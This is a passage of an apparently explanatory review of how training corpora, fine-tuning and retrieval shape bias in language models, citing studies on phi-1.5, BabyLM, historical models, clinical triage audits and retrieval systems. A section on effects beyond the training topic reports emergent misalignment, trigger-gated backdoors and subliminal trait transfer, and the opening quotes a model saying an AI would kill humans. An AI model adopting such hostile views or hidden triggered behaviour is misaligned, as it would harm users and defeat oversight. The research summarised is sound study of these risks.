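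One prompt was about the first thing a newly self-aware AI would do. Falcon's answer was to kill all the humans, a familiar science fiction plot. Phi-1.5's answer was to try to understand the motives behind the instructions it had been given, followed by a fairly long explanation of the psychology of other minds.

Llama 2 and Falcon differ from phi-1.5 in many ways besides their training text. Li and colleagues also trained two models that make better comparisons because they share phi-1.5's architecture. One was trained only on filtered web text and code, and the other on a mixture of web and synthetic text. They used these models to show that the textbooks made phi-1.5 more capable. On a test of common sense, phi-1.5 got 73% right, the web-only model 60%, and the model trained on the mixture 74%. But they report no results for either web-trained model on the 86 prompts, so it is unclear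 how much of the improvement on those prompts came from leaving out web text.

Phi-1.5 was not trained on ordinary web pages, but it still failed on 40% of the prompts in Li and colleagues' test. They acknowledge that the model can produce toxic output. The test covered only openly offensive answers, so a model could pass it while recommending different jobs to men and women.

### A dose of business filings

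*BeanCounter* (Wang and Levy, 2024), the paper that introduced the corpus of company filings, compares phi-1.5 with Pythia, a model of almost the same size. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of books, papers and web pages. Both models completed sentence openings chosen to elicit toxic text. Perspective, the toxicity classifier, scored 5.8% of Pythia's completions and 2.2% of phi-1.5's at 0.5 or higher. This comparison is fairer than the one with Llama 2 and Falcon, although Pythia and phi-1.5 still differ in more than their corpora.

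Wang and Levy then trained both models on 1 billion tokens of BeanCounter. This was a small addition to models that had already finished pretraining, so it can't show how a model trained only on filings would behave. Wang and Levy leave that question to future work. The share of toxic completions fell to 3.9% for Pythia and 1.8% for phi-1.5, which the paper reports as reductions of 33% and 18%. The average Perspective score fell less, by 14% for Pythia and under 2% for phi-1.5. The filings seem to have made the worst outputs rarer without changing the rest much, at least for phi-1.5. That is still useful, since the worst outputs probably do the most harm. But Pythia was still more toxic after training on the filings than phi-1.5 had been before.

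The benefit was also uneven, which an average across groups would hide. Wang and Levy calculated a safety score for each of 13 marginalised groups. The score is higher when a model is less likely to produce toxic sentences about a group than harmless ones. Pythia's score rose for every group, by 6% to 21%. Phi-1.5's rose by 3% to 7% for nine groups but did not rise for Jewish people, Latinos, Mexicans or people with physical disabilities.

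Wang and Levy acknowledge other weaknesses of the corpus. Words such as "he" and "his" appear in far more filings than "she" and "her", so a model trained on them may treat people as male by default. Terms for sexual orientation appear in only 0.32% of filings. They also point out that companies write filings to present themselves well, and that a filing can comply with the rules and still mislead. A model trained on such text might learn to deceive its users in ways that are hard to detect. Toxicity scores wouldn't reveal this, because the most misleading passages are probably polite.

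### Changing a small corpus before training

A small enough corpus makes it practical to change one thing in the text, train a new model and see what happens. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, did this with the corpus of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train good models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard or read by the age of 13. The corpus includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia text. Each experiment took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a model Google released in 2018.

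A corpus meant to resemble a child's experience had more toxic sentences and a stronger skew towards male terms than a reconstruction of BERT's training data, which came from Wikipedia and books. Classifiers labelled 3.1% of the child-oriented corpus's sentences toxic, compared with just under 1% in the reconstruction. The ratio of male to female terms was 2 to 1, compared with about 1.4 to 1 in BERT's data.

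Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with two sets of test sentences that pair a stereotype with its opposite. A model with no preference would favour the stereotype half the time. Models with better language skills tended to favour it more often, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLM models and 0.75 across 16 standard ones. So a change that merely makes a model worse at language may also make it look less biased. Trhlik and colleagues therefore paired their main experiments with control runs.

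They first balanced the genders in the corpus. For every sentence with a gendered term, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Bias no longer grew during training the way it had on the original corpus. Language skills developed more slowly at first but ended close to the level reached on the original corpus. In a control run, they instead duplicated the same number of random sentences. Language skills suffered equally but bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction in bias came from the balancing. Repeating the balanced run from four random starting points gave much the same result.

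They then removed every sentence that the classifiers had flagged as toxic or hateful, 3.4% of the corpus. This significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed language skills. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed language skills about as much but did not reduce bias as much. This is some of the best evidence for curation. Longpre and colleagues had found that models trained on filtered text produce less toxic output, and this experiment suggests that removing toxic text also weakens stereotypes, a different kind of problem.

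How toxic text is removed also matters. In another run, Trhlik and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, and dropped only the few it couldn't fix. The model's language skills improved a little, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus. Stereotypes may also survive polite wording, as the associations in court opinions do.

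Another method randomly swaps references to race and gender throughout the corpus, so that each topic occurs about equally often with each group. This reduced bias more than adding the gender-reversed copies had, and it slightly improved the model's language skills.

Trhlik and colleagues recommend using these small models for exploration and then testing promising methods on larger ones. Their main measure averages over several kinds of stereotype. It could fall even if one kind became stronger, so a lower score doesn't rule out bias moving from one group to another. A model's preference between two sentences is also only a rough guide to how it would behave in a practical task.

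### What machine-written text keeps from its sources

Machine-written corpora are now far larger than phi-1.5's textbooks. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages, which the company Krutrim built because the web contains so little text in those languages. For most of the corpus, a language model used a web page as the basis for a new text, such as a textbook section, a blog post or a story. Krutrim could therefore compare the bias in the new text with the bias in the source pages.

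Manoj and colleagues used the word association test to measure how strongly the text linked Hindu and Muslim terms with positive and negative words. The effect size, which has a maximum of 2, was 1.43 in the web sources for Hindi textbook sections and 1.14 in the synthetic sections. Rewriting the material as a textbook weakened the stereotype by about a fifth on this measure, but left it above the 1.0 that they treat as a sign of strong bias. Another of their analyses, based on a million texts, gave 1.3 for the textbook style, so the true reduction may be smaller.

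Religious bias was also high in other formats, with effect sizes of 1.39 for blog posts and 1.73 for text in the style of the how-to website wikiHow. Gender bias was highest in stories, at 1.58. Caste bias was highest in text written for imaginary people, such as a software engineer from Bangalore. The format a curator chooses when generating text with a model therefore affects which stereotypes the text contains.

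Manoj and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by replacing about 20 stereotyped examples for each religious term with new ones that reversed the stereotype, linking Islam with positive words and Hinduism with negative ones. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29. This approach makes the average more even by adding hostility towards a second group, which doesn't make the corpus fairer to a reader who comes across one of the new hostile passages.

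These figures describe the text, not the models trained on it. Manoj and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights on web text and on their synthetic text, but compared only the models' abilities, which were similar. It remains to be tested whether a model trained on the synthetic sections would produce less prejudiced text about religion.

### Models that stop at a date

The strictest way to keep the web out is to use only text from before it existed. Several groups have trained models on text from before a cut-off date, mostly for the benefit of historians:

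| Model | Weights | Training text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | From 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English | Before 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Up to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish | 1918 |

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, makers of Ranke-4B, explain its purpose in *History LLMs*, a report on a workshop they held in Zurich. They say that a modern model can't exclude its knowledge of later events, however carefully a historian words the prompt. It can't discuss the Munich Agreement of 1938 as someone in 1938 would have, because it has learned about the war that followed. They say that models trained only on older text more reliably reproduce the "beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments" of the period.

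For these developers, a model that reproduces the prejudices of 1913 is working as intended. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) includes a content warning that its Polish models reproduce the prejudice of their time, including antisemitic statements. This prejudice didn't come from the web, so the web cannot be the only source of bias in language models. However, the warning doesn't measure how common such statements are, and old text would be a strange choice for anyone who wanted a fair model. The example is most relevant to curators who pick old text because it is free to use.

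An antisemitic model is plainly biased if the standard is equal treatment, but it might be accurate if the standard is the period's writing, in which case a model that avoided the subject would be biased. Even then, there are reasons to doubt that the model reflects the period accurately, because the surviving texts are a skewed sample. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points to biases in the historical record about everyday speech and marginalised people, which digitisation and the choice of texts can make worse. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that training may smooth over differences between documents, so a model of the 1870s may be poor at sounding like any particular group from that time. Göttlich and colleagues report one workshop speaker's warning that such models are "never neutral reconstructions of the past".

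Gaps in a corpus can have mundane causes. Kocur left out the Polish National Library's digital collection, which has the best newspapers and magazines of the period, because its text was not openly available when Kocur assembled the corpus in 2026. The periodicals in the corpus come from other libraries' scans.

Later text is also hard to keep out. Kocur found that catalogue dates were unreliable and had to search for modern words, such as "gestapo", and for publishers' notices. Some later text remained, mostly in recent translations of older books, but Kocur estimates that it makes up no more than 0.38% of the corpus. The resulting models are much worse at predicting vocabulary from after 1918 than older vocabulary, which suggests that the filtering mostly worked. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar check on TypewriterLM, which assigned lower probabilities to text about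 historical events after its cut-off, while a modern Llama model showed no such change.

The later stages of training can introduce present-day influences, since the example answers for fine-tuning normally come from people today or from another model. TypewriterLM's developers took their example answers directly from historical documents. The chat version of talkie learned from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, but its developers then trained it further using another language model to judge its answers. If that judge is a modern model, its judgments may have softened attitudes learned from the old books. The version without this extra training is therefore better suited to studying the effect of the corpus.

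Talkie was released on 27 April 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026). It is especially useful for research on bias because its developers also released a model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on modern web text. Each has 13 billion weights, about 70 times as many as the largest models in the HC4 comparison. *Introducing talkie* raises the question of how much of what researchers know about language models concerns human language and culture in general, and how much concerns only the web. Comparing the two models can help answer that question for bias. If both make the same assumption about nurses, it can be explained without the web. The web becomes a much more likely cause if only the modern model makes the assumption, although a century of social change could also explain the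 difference.

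## Fine-tuning a general model on specialist text

Unlike pretraining on a curated corpus, fine-tuning adds to what a model has already learned from the web. Whatever the specialist examples don't cover may stay mostly unchanged.

### What fine-tuning changes

Let W₀ be a model's weights after pretraining. Fine-tuning produces

W = W₀ + ΔW

where ΔW is a change that reduces the error on the new examples. Nothing in this procedure looks for old associations in order to erase them. Suppose a model assumes that nurses are women, and a developer fine-tunes it on radiology reports that never mention nurses. None of the reports produces an error that would correct the assumption.

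A popular lightweight method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves W₀ unchanged and learns ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 learns 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Subtracting ΔW restores the original model. But a small ΔW can still change a model's behaviour greatly, so this arithmetic can't show how much of an old bias survives.

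Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They scored the resulting models on 32 biases, including stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the pretraining text may not explain the whole difference. Results from fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the same conclusion.

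A bias that comes from pretraining may not be visible until after fine-tuning, so a developer who tests only the base model could miss it. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero before fine-tuning, on a scale from −1 to 1. After each was fine-tuned on its own data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports a similar pattern for misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. On questions the model could otherwise answer, such cues changed its answer 5.3% of the time before fine-tuning on example answers and 57.7% afterwards. Base models already contained a weak internal signal for these cues, and later training made it three to five times stronger.

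The choice of starting model is part of the curation because it also affects bias. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examines models that label Bengali text as positive or negative. Whether a model favoured a gender, religion or nationality depended on the combination of pretrained model and dataset. Fine-tuning BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali, produced fewer consistently biased models than fine-tuning the multilingual mBERT.

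### Older studies of classifiers

Research on an earlier generation of models attributed more of the bias to fine-tuning data. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and to identify toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

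In one experiment, researchers altered a pretrained model in several ways before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to its word vectors, applied an algorithm meant to remove gender bias, or erased its pretraining by replacing all its weights with random ones. The bias of the final classifiers barely changed. For example, the classifier recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often from biographies that originally used "he" as from those that used "she", even though the pronouns had been removed from the text. This ratio held whatever the strength of the bias-removal algorithm.

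The fine-tuning data explained much more than the pretrained model's bias did. For each occupation, Steed and colleagues divided the classifier's success rate on women's biographies by its success rate on men's. A 10% increase in the prevalence of "she" biographies in the training data was associated with a 6.5% increase in this ratio. The ratio changed by only 0.5% with a reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one the algorithm had achieved for nurses.

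The obvious corrections to the fine-tuning data failed to fix pretrained classifiers. Balancing men's and women's biographies within each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. For the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues tried removing comments that mentioned identity terms such as "gay", but this reduced bias only in models with no pretraining. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" toxic, and they suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from insulting uses of the word on the web. If so, removing the comments from the specialist data left the classifier to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

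In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) ran similar experiments with BERT and got broadly the same results. Balancing the biographies again made no difference, but deleting the 75 words most closely associated with "he" and "she" reduced the pretrained model's bias for every occupation. They say in the abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the failure of balancing. The choice of words to remove seems to matter more than the overall counts.

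These two studies tested something different from what Itzhak and colleagues tested, although their findings appear to conflict. The classifiers learned from many labelled examples of the same judgement they were later tested on. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned on general instructions and tested for biases that the instructions were not designed to teach. Perhaps fine-tuning data matters most for the task it teaches, and pretraining for everything else. BERT and RoBERTa are also very small by current standards and only chose labels in these studies, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

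### Ten models in an emergency department

More recently, *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten open models on 352 real children's cases. The models rated each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), a scale that nurses in American emergency departments commonly use. The audit then repeated each case with one line added, such as the patient's race or insurance status, and checked whether the rating changed. The prompt told the models to ignore such details.

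The team had also fine-tuned one of the ten models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on more than 117,000 triage cases. The fine-tuned model changed its rating in 5.27% of tests, compared with 16.02% before fine-tuning. The audit's detailed results average slightly higher than these headline rates, at about 6% after fine-tuning and 20% before, but the improvement is just as large.

The team excluded one medical model because its answers to identical prompts varied so much. The table covers the other nine. "Social details" means insurance, income, neighbourhood and housing, and a "large" change means a change of more than one level.

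| Model | Type | Changed by race or language | Changed by social details | Large changes by race or language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Triage | 4.6% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 19.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | General | 22.8% | 25.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | General | 57.7% | 58.6% | 31.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 52.8% | 56.8% | 19.7% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | Medical | 10.5% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
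| MedGemma-4B | Medical | 12.6% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 40.5% | 41.0% | 29.7% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | Medical | 71.7% | 70.7% | 54.9% |

Medical training did not guarantee stability, since two of the medical models were among the most stable and two were among the least. The larger medical models did worse than the smaller ones, and the large general models also did badly. The Qwen pair is the best evidence about fine-tuning because it is the audit's only comparison of a model with its own earlier version.

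A model could also pass this test by ignoring anything added to a case. To rule this out, the team added clinical facts that should raise the urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, and the original model raised it in 85.8%.

The fine-tuned model was also stable on a second set of cases from outside the hospital, but it may have seen those cases during training, which weakens this evidence. Both the second set and the fine-tuning data included 245 handbook-style cases.

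The fine-tuned model was still sensitive to some added details. Adding that a child had commercial insurance led it to lower the urgency in 7.7% of cases, compared with 4.0% for adding that the child was uninsured. It did worse than the original model when the child arrived during a busy night or weekend, lowering the urgency in 37 of the 352 cases, while the original did so in 25. The difference could be chance, but if it is real, fine-tuning made the results worse for children who arrive at those times while improving the average.

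The ratings' sensitivity to race, language and social details fell by more than two thirds, and large changes in rating almost disappeared. This is one of the better results for narrowing if the standard is that the same clinical facts should get the same rating.

### What the triage test can't detect

The fine-tuned model learned from nurses' ratings, which are proxy labels for how urgent each case really was. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies of both adult and children's emergency departments that found that nurses' ratings differed by sex, race, ethnicity, language and insurance. They acknowledge that their model may have inherited such biases.

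A counterfactual test can easily miss bias that a model has learned indirectly. Suppose nurses underestimate the urgency of children whose parents need an interpreter, and also write shorter notes about them because the conversation is harder. A model trained on these records could learn to associate short notes with low urgency. A tester who adds "requires interpreter" to a case leaves the rest of the note unchanged, so the rating stays the same and the model passes. But in a real emergency department, these children's notes would tend to be shorter, and the model would underestimate their urgency just as the nurses did.

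In symbols, let f(x, c) be the model's rating of clinical note x with added detail c. The test measures

f(x, c) − f(x)

The same x appears in both terms, so if the model rates x too low because of who usually has notes like x, the error cancels out.

Training on nurses' ratings can also reduce a disparity. Suppose two equally large groups of children have identical notes, and nurses rated 50% of one group and 40% of the other as urgent. A model trained only on the notes and ratings can't tell the groups apart, so it learns a rate of about 45% for both. The disparity remains only to the extent that the notes differ between the groups. To check whether it remains, a tester would need to compare the model's errors across groups, using evidence that doesn't come from the nurses' judgement, such as which children later became seriously ill.

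### Medical models and stereotypes

*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar et al., 2025) tested 13 models on medical questions in 15 languages. To measure gender stereotyping, it had the models fill in blanks in medical sentences and counted how often they chose a neutral word such as "they". The three medical models chose neutral words least often as a group, though not in every individual comparison. The table shows the percentage of neutral answers for these three and five others, with languages grouped by how much text is available in them.

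| Model | Type | High-resource languages | Mid-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Medical | 32.0 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| UltraMedical | Medical | 28.5 | 23.0 | 18.8 |
| MMedLlama | Medical | 33.8 | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Small general | 37.3 | 30.3 | 26.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | Small general | 48.9 | 64.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | Small general | 22.3 | 30.7 | 11.3 |
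| DeepSeek-R1-Llama | Large general | 29.8 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Commercial | 56.5 | 83.7 | 52.8 |

The medical models are small, so comparing them with Gemini is weak evidence about the effect of medical training. But size can't fully explain their weaker results, because Llama-3.2-3B is even smaller and beat all three in every language group. A fairer test would compare each medical model with the general model it was built from, but CLINIC doesn't include those comparisons.

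The measure is also questionable because it rewards only one way of avoiding a stereotype. A model that wrote "he" and "she" equally often would score zero, even though it met the standard of parity. Medical fine-tuning might also lower the score by changing a model's style, since case reports normally give the patient's sex.

The medical models also did worse than the other groups on two other CLINIC tests. In one, models were asked to choose which patient deserved priority, for example whether a rich or a poor patient should get the last ventilator. The right response was to refuse, and the medical models refused less often. In the other, they linked medical roles and conditions to particular nationalities more than the other groups did. Medical fine-tuning may have caused the first result by weakening the general models' earlier training in when to refuse. Ghosh and colleagues suggest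 that differences in size, training data and alignment may all have contributed to their results.

Another 2026 comparison suggests that medical models should not be treated as one category. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions. Of the six models they tested, the most stable and the least stable were both medical models: MedGemma 27B, with an answer-change rate of 16.0%, and OpenBioLLM 8B, at 59.3%. MedGemma's result contrasts with the triage audit, where both of the larger MedGemma models did poorly.

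Some of the changes in this comparison were probably noise, because the medical models ran at a setting that makes their answers partly random. Purkayastha and colleagues also added the same kind of opening to every question, so some prompts described the same person as a "45-year-old white male" and, later in the same sentence, as a 25-year-old woman. The study is more useful for illustrating that stability depends on the task than for ranking models.

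### Pain management in general models

Before fine-tuning a model to remove a bias, a developer should check that the general model has it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 general models in November 2026, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Some ran under more than one setting, which made 24 configurations. The models read cases of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. The cases differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name.

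Young and Matthews compared each patient with a white man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases that a clinician wrote, no average difference in pain rating exceeded 0.17 points. Six differences were significant under a weaker correction that treated each configuration and outcome separately, and all six favoured Black patients.

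The results for opioids are less certain. In an earlier part of the study, which used four models and only six cases, the data couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The clinician-written cases narrowed that range considerably, but some differences of around 10 points remained possible. All the models gave short answers in a fixed format, so the study can't show what they would write in a long clinical note.

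The models differed much more from one another. For the white male patient, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Even two copies of the same model, run on different systems and at different numerical precision, differed by about 25 percentage points. A hospital's choice of model may therefore affect a patient's treatment more than the patient's race does, at least on this task.

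The study also shows how easily an audit can produce a false finding. In the name-based test, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. Nearly all of this difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If that had been the only white male name in the test, the result would have looked like a bias against white men.

In earlier tests on the same set of clinician-written cases, GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender. Young and Matthews suggest that later training to follow instructions removed the most direct form of this bias, but they did not test this. Corpus curation fits their results less well, because none of these models was narrowed to medical text. By contrast, the tiny models trained only on HC4 often changed their opioid predictions when a prompt named an ethnic group.

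### When patients use their own words

A model can treat race and sex even-handedly and still do worse for people who don't use clinical language. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 medical exam questions and had another model retell each case three times, once in a clinician's voice and twice as a patient's account. One patient's account was framed by money and work troubles, and the other by family and tradition. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts.

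All 12 models that Singh and colleagues tested were less accurate on the patients' accounts. Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the first patient voice and 53.1% with the second, so the models made an average of 26% more errors with the patient voices. In one case, a patient with dementia said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," but most of the models chose a type of dementia known for causing hallucinations.

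Two of the 12 models were medical, and specialist training didn't prevent the gap in either. One of them, MedGemma-4B, had the second-largest gap, losing about 15 points in whichever patient voice it handled worse. This would make sense if medical training text comes mostly from professionals, since such text contains few examples of patients describing their own symptoms. But the study didn't compare the medical models with their base models, so we can't tell whether specialist training widened the gap or just failed to close it.

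The patient's voice may not be the only cause of the gap. The patients' accounts were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often added details, and the model that wrote them used a more random setting. Singh and colleagues found that neither length nor added details explained the gap. In 84 of the accounts framed by money and work that also included the original case word for word, accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's voice. The accounts are artificial, and three physicians rated them somewhat less realistic than the clinical versions, so the gap for real patients could be larger or smaller.

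Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14% of the gap. When the models first rewrote the account as a clinical case and then answered from the rewrite, the gap halved and accuracy on the patients' accounts rose by 3.9 points. A hospital could do this without any fine-tuning, although the rewrites sometimes included invented details.

### Effects beyond the training topic

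Fine-tuning on specialist text can also change how a model behaves on subjects the text never mentions.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing computer code with security flaws that it didn't mention. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When asked what it thought about women and men, the fine-tuned model gave some crudely sexist answers. The training data contained nothing about gender, so a search for biased text would have found nothing to remove.

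Fine-tuning on insecure code led models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions only under certain conditions. The apparent intent behind the code mattered, because the effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The variety of examples also mattered, since training on 500 different examples had a much weaker effect than training on 6,000. The effect was weaker in some other models than in GPT-4o, and even GPT-4o's answers mostly remained normal. In a further experiment, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

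Fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model hostile, so these results don't suggest that ordinary medical or legal text would. The risk is greater if a specialist collection contains many examples of an assistant giving harmful advice as though it were good.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed one model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

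The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same or nearly the same weights. When they came from different base models, the trait generally didn't pass. Cloud and colleagues help explain this by proving that if both models have the same starting weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. The student also had to train on the lists, since reading them in a prompt didn't pass on the trait.

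This matters for curated collections because many of them now include machine-written text. The Qwen triage model, for instance, learned from more than 117,000 cases that a language model had written up. If that language model started from the same weights as Qwen2.5-7B, some of its traits could have passed to the triage model without a reviewer being able to detect them in the text. If the two models are unrelated, this is much less likely, though the triage model could still learn any bias expressed in the wording of the cases.

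## Answering from a closed set of documents

Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. The company controls the document collection completely, but the software that searches it and the model that writes the answer usually come from other companies, which trained them on other text.

### From a document to an answer

Someone first decides which documents to include. This choice is the most obvious source of bias, since a collection can repeat one viewpoint or leave a group out. For example, if head office wrote the whole staff handbook, it may contain little about how the rules work in the warehouse.

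Software then splits the documents into chunks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, used chunks of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 128. A split can separate a rule from its exception, and the system may fetch one without the other. Some systems also shorten the documents. For *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (2024), Wu, Li and colleagues kept only the first 100 words of each Wikipedia document, so their searchable collection lacked anything that articles tend to mention near the end.

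Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. Its developers trained it on text the organisation didn't choose, and it can learn associations like those researchers found in court opinions and children's books. The vector for a question about strong leaders might therefore be closer to the vectors for passages about men than to those for equally relevant passages about women.

When a user asks a question, the system turns it into a vector too and fetches the closest chunks, often three to five. If it fetches five, the sixth-closest has no influence on the answer. The wording of the question also affects which chunks are fetched, because a question about the benefits of a policy will tend to fetch passages about benefits. An older search method, BM25, compares words instead of vectors. This avoids learned associations but favours documents that use the questioner's vocabulary.

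Finally, the general model writes the answer from the question and the chunks, and may fall back on its training where the chunks lack the needed information or conflict.

### Five passages and a majority

Suppose that 70% of the relevant passages in a collection favour view A and the rest favour view B. The system draws five passages independently, and the model adopts whichever view has the majority. The chance that at least three of the five favour A is

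P = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The answer therefore favours A about 84% of the time, although only 70% of the passages do. Drawing more passages widens this gap. With 15 passages, the answer favours A 95% of the time, and a view found in 30% of the sources appears in one answer out of 20.

Real retrieval does not draw passages independently. The search returns the passages closest to the question, so the same question normally fetches the same five from a given collection each time. The 84% is then at best an average over many different questions, and the way passages cluster can raise or lower it. If the five passages are near-copies of one press release, they amount to a single draw, and A wins 70% of the time. If every set of five mirrors the collection, with three or four passages for A, then A wins every time. If questions tend to use A's vocabulary,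 A's share of the fetched passages will be higher than 70%. At 80%, independent draws would give A 94% of the answers.

The majority rule is also a simplification. A model that described both views in proportion to the passages would give A 70% of the space on average, matching the collection's balance. A system exaggerates A's majority when it turns mixed evidence into a single answer. That exaggeration may be desirable if A is true, because the answers will be right more often than the passages are.

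### Three levels of cleaning

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested how much cleaning the collection helps. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models on three tasks: predicting whether a student's reading score was high or low, answering questions that tempt a model to rely on a stereotype, and continuing a conversation. For each task, they built collections in which between 0% and 100% of the items were unfair. In the fully unfair student records, for instance, every girl had a high reading score and every boy a low one.

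The first level was an uncleaned collection. Answers became biased when only 20% of the items were unfair, and fairness generally fell further as that share rose. On the stereotype questions, a wholly unfair collection reduced the GPT models' fairness only slightly on race and sexual orientation, but more on religion and age. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because developers had worked more on reducing the better-known biases.

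At the second level, the collection was clean for one kind of bias but not for another, and this didn't reliably keep answers fair in the clean category. GPT-4o became less fair about race when the collection contained biased items about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity, even though all the items about race were fair. GPT-4o mini was also affected, but by different categories. Answers about some categories, such as physical appearance, became fairer when the biased items concerned something else, so these results don't give a curator a simple rule about what to clean first.

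The third level was a collection with no unfair items. All four models were still less fair on the student records than they were without documents. On the other two tasks, most categories got worse to some extent, and the GPT models consistently did worse on age, gender and socioeconomic status. Hu and colleagues attribute this to documents making a model more confident. Suppose a question asks which of two people, one old and one young, forgot an appointment, but doesn't give enough information to tell. A cautious model names neither. Given documents, the model is more likely to name one of them, and its guess may follow a stereotype.

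Wu and colleagues found a similar loss of caution. They asked Llama 3 8B which of two Wikipedia entries, one for a man and one for a woman, was relevant to a topic when neither was. Without documents, the model correctly answered "Neither" 52% of the time. With five retrieved passages, it did so only 22% of the time, and its tilt towards the women's entries grew from 6 percentage points to 17. A version of the system that first judged whether it needed to search was correct 35% of the time, with a tilt of 3 points.

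There are two reasons not to read too much into the third level. The clean items for the stereotype questions were worked examples whose facts settled the answer, so they may have taught the model to name someone every time, which an ordinary company handbook wouldn't do. For the student records, one measure treats predictions as fair if girls and boys are given high scores equally often. If girls in the real records read better than boys, accurate documents will make the model's predictions more accurate but less fair by that measure.

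### Small models and large ones

Zhang and colleagues got a more encouraging result with larger models. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements, such as a claim that a racial group never tells the truth. Each model answered without documents and then with three passages retrieved from either web pages or Wikipedia. They searched with BM25 and with Contriever, an embedding model. The table gives the percentage of stereotypes each model agreed with.

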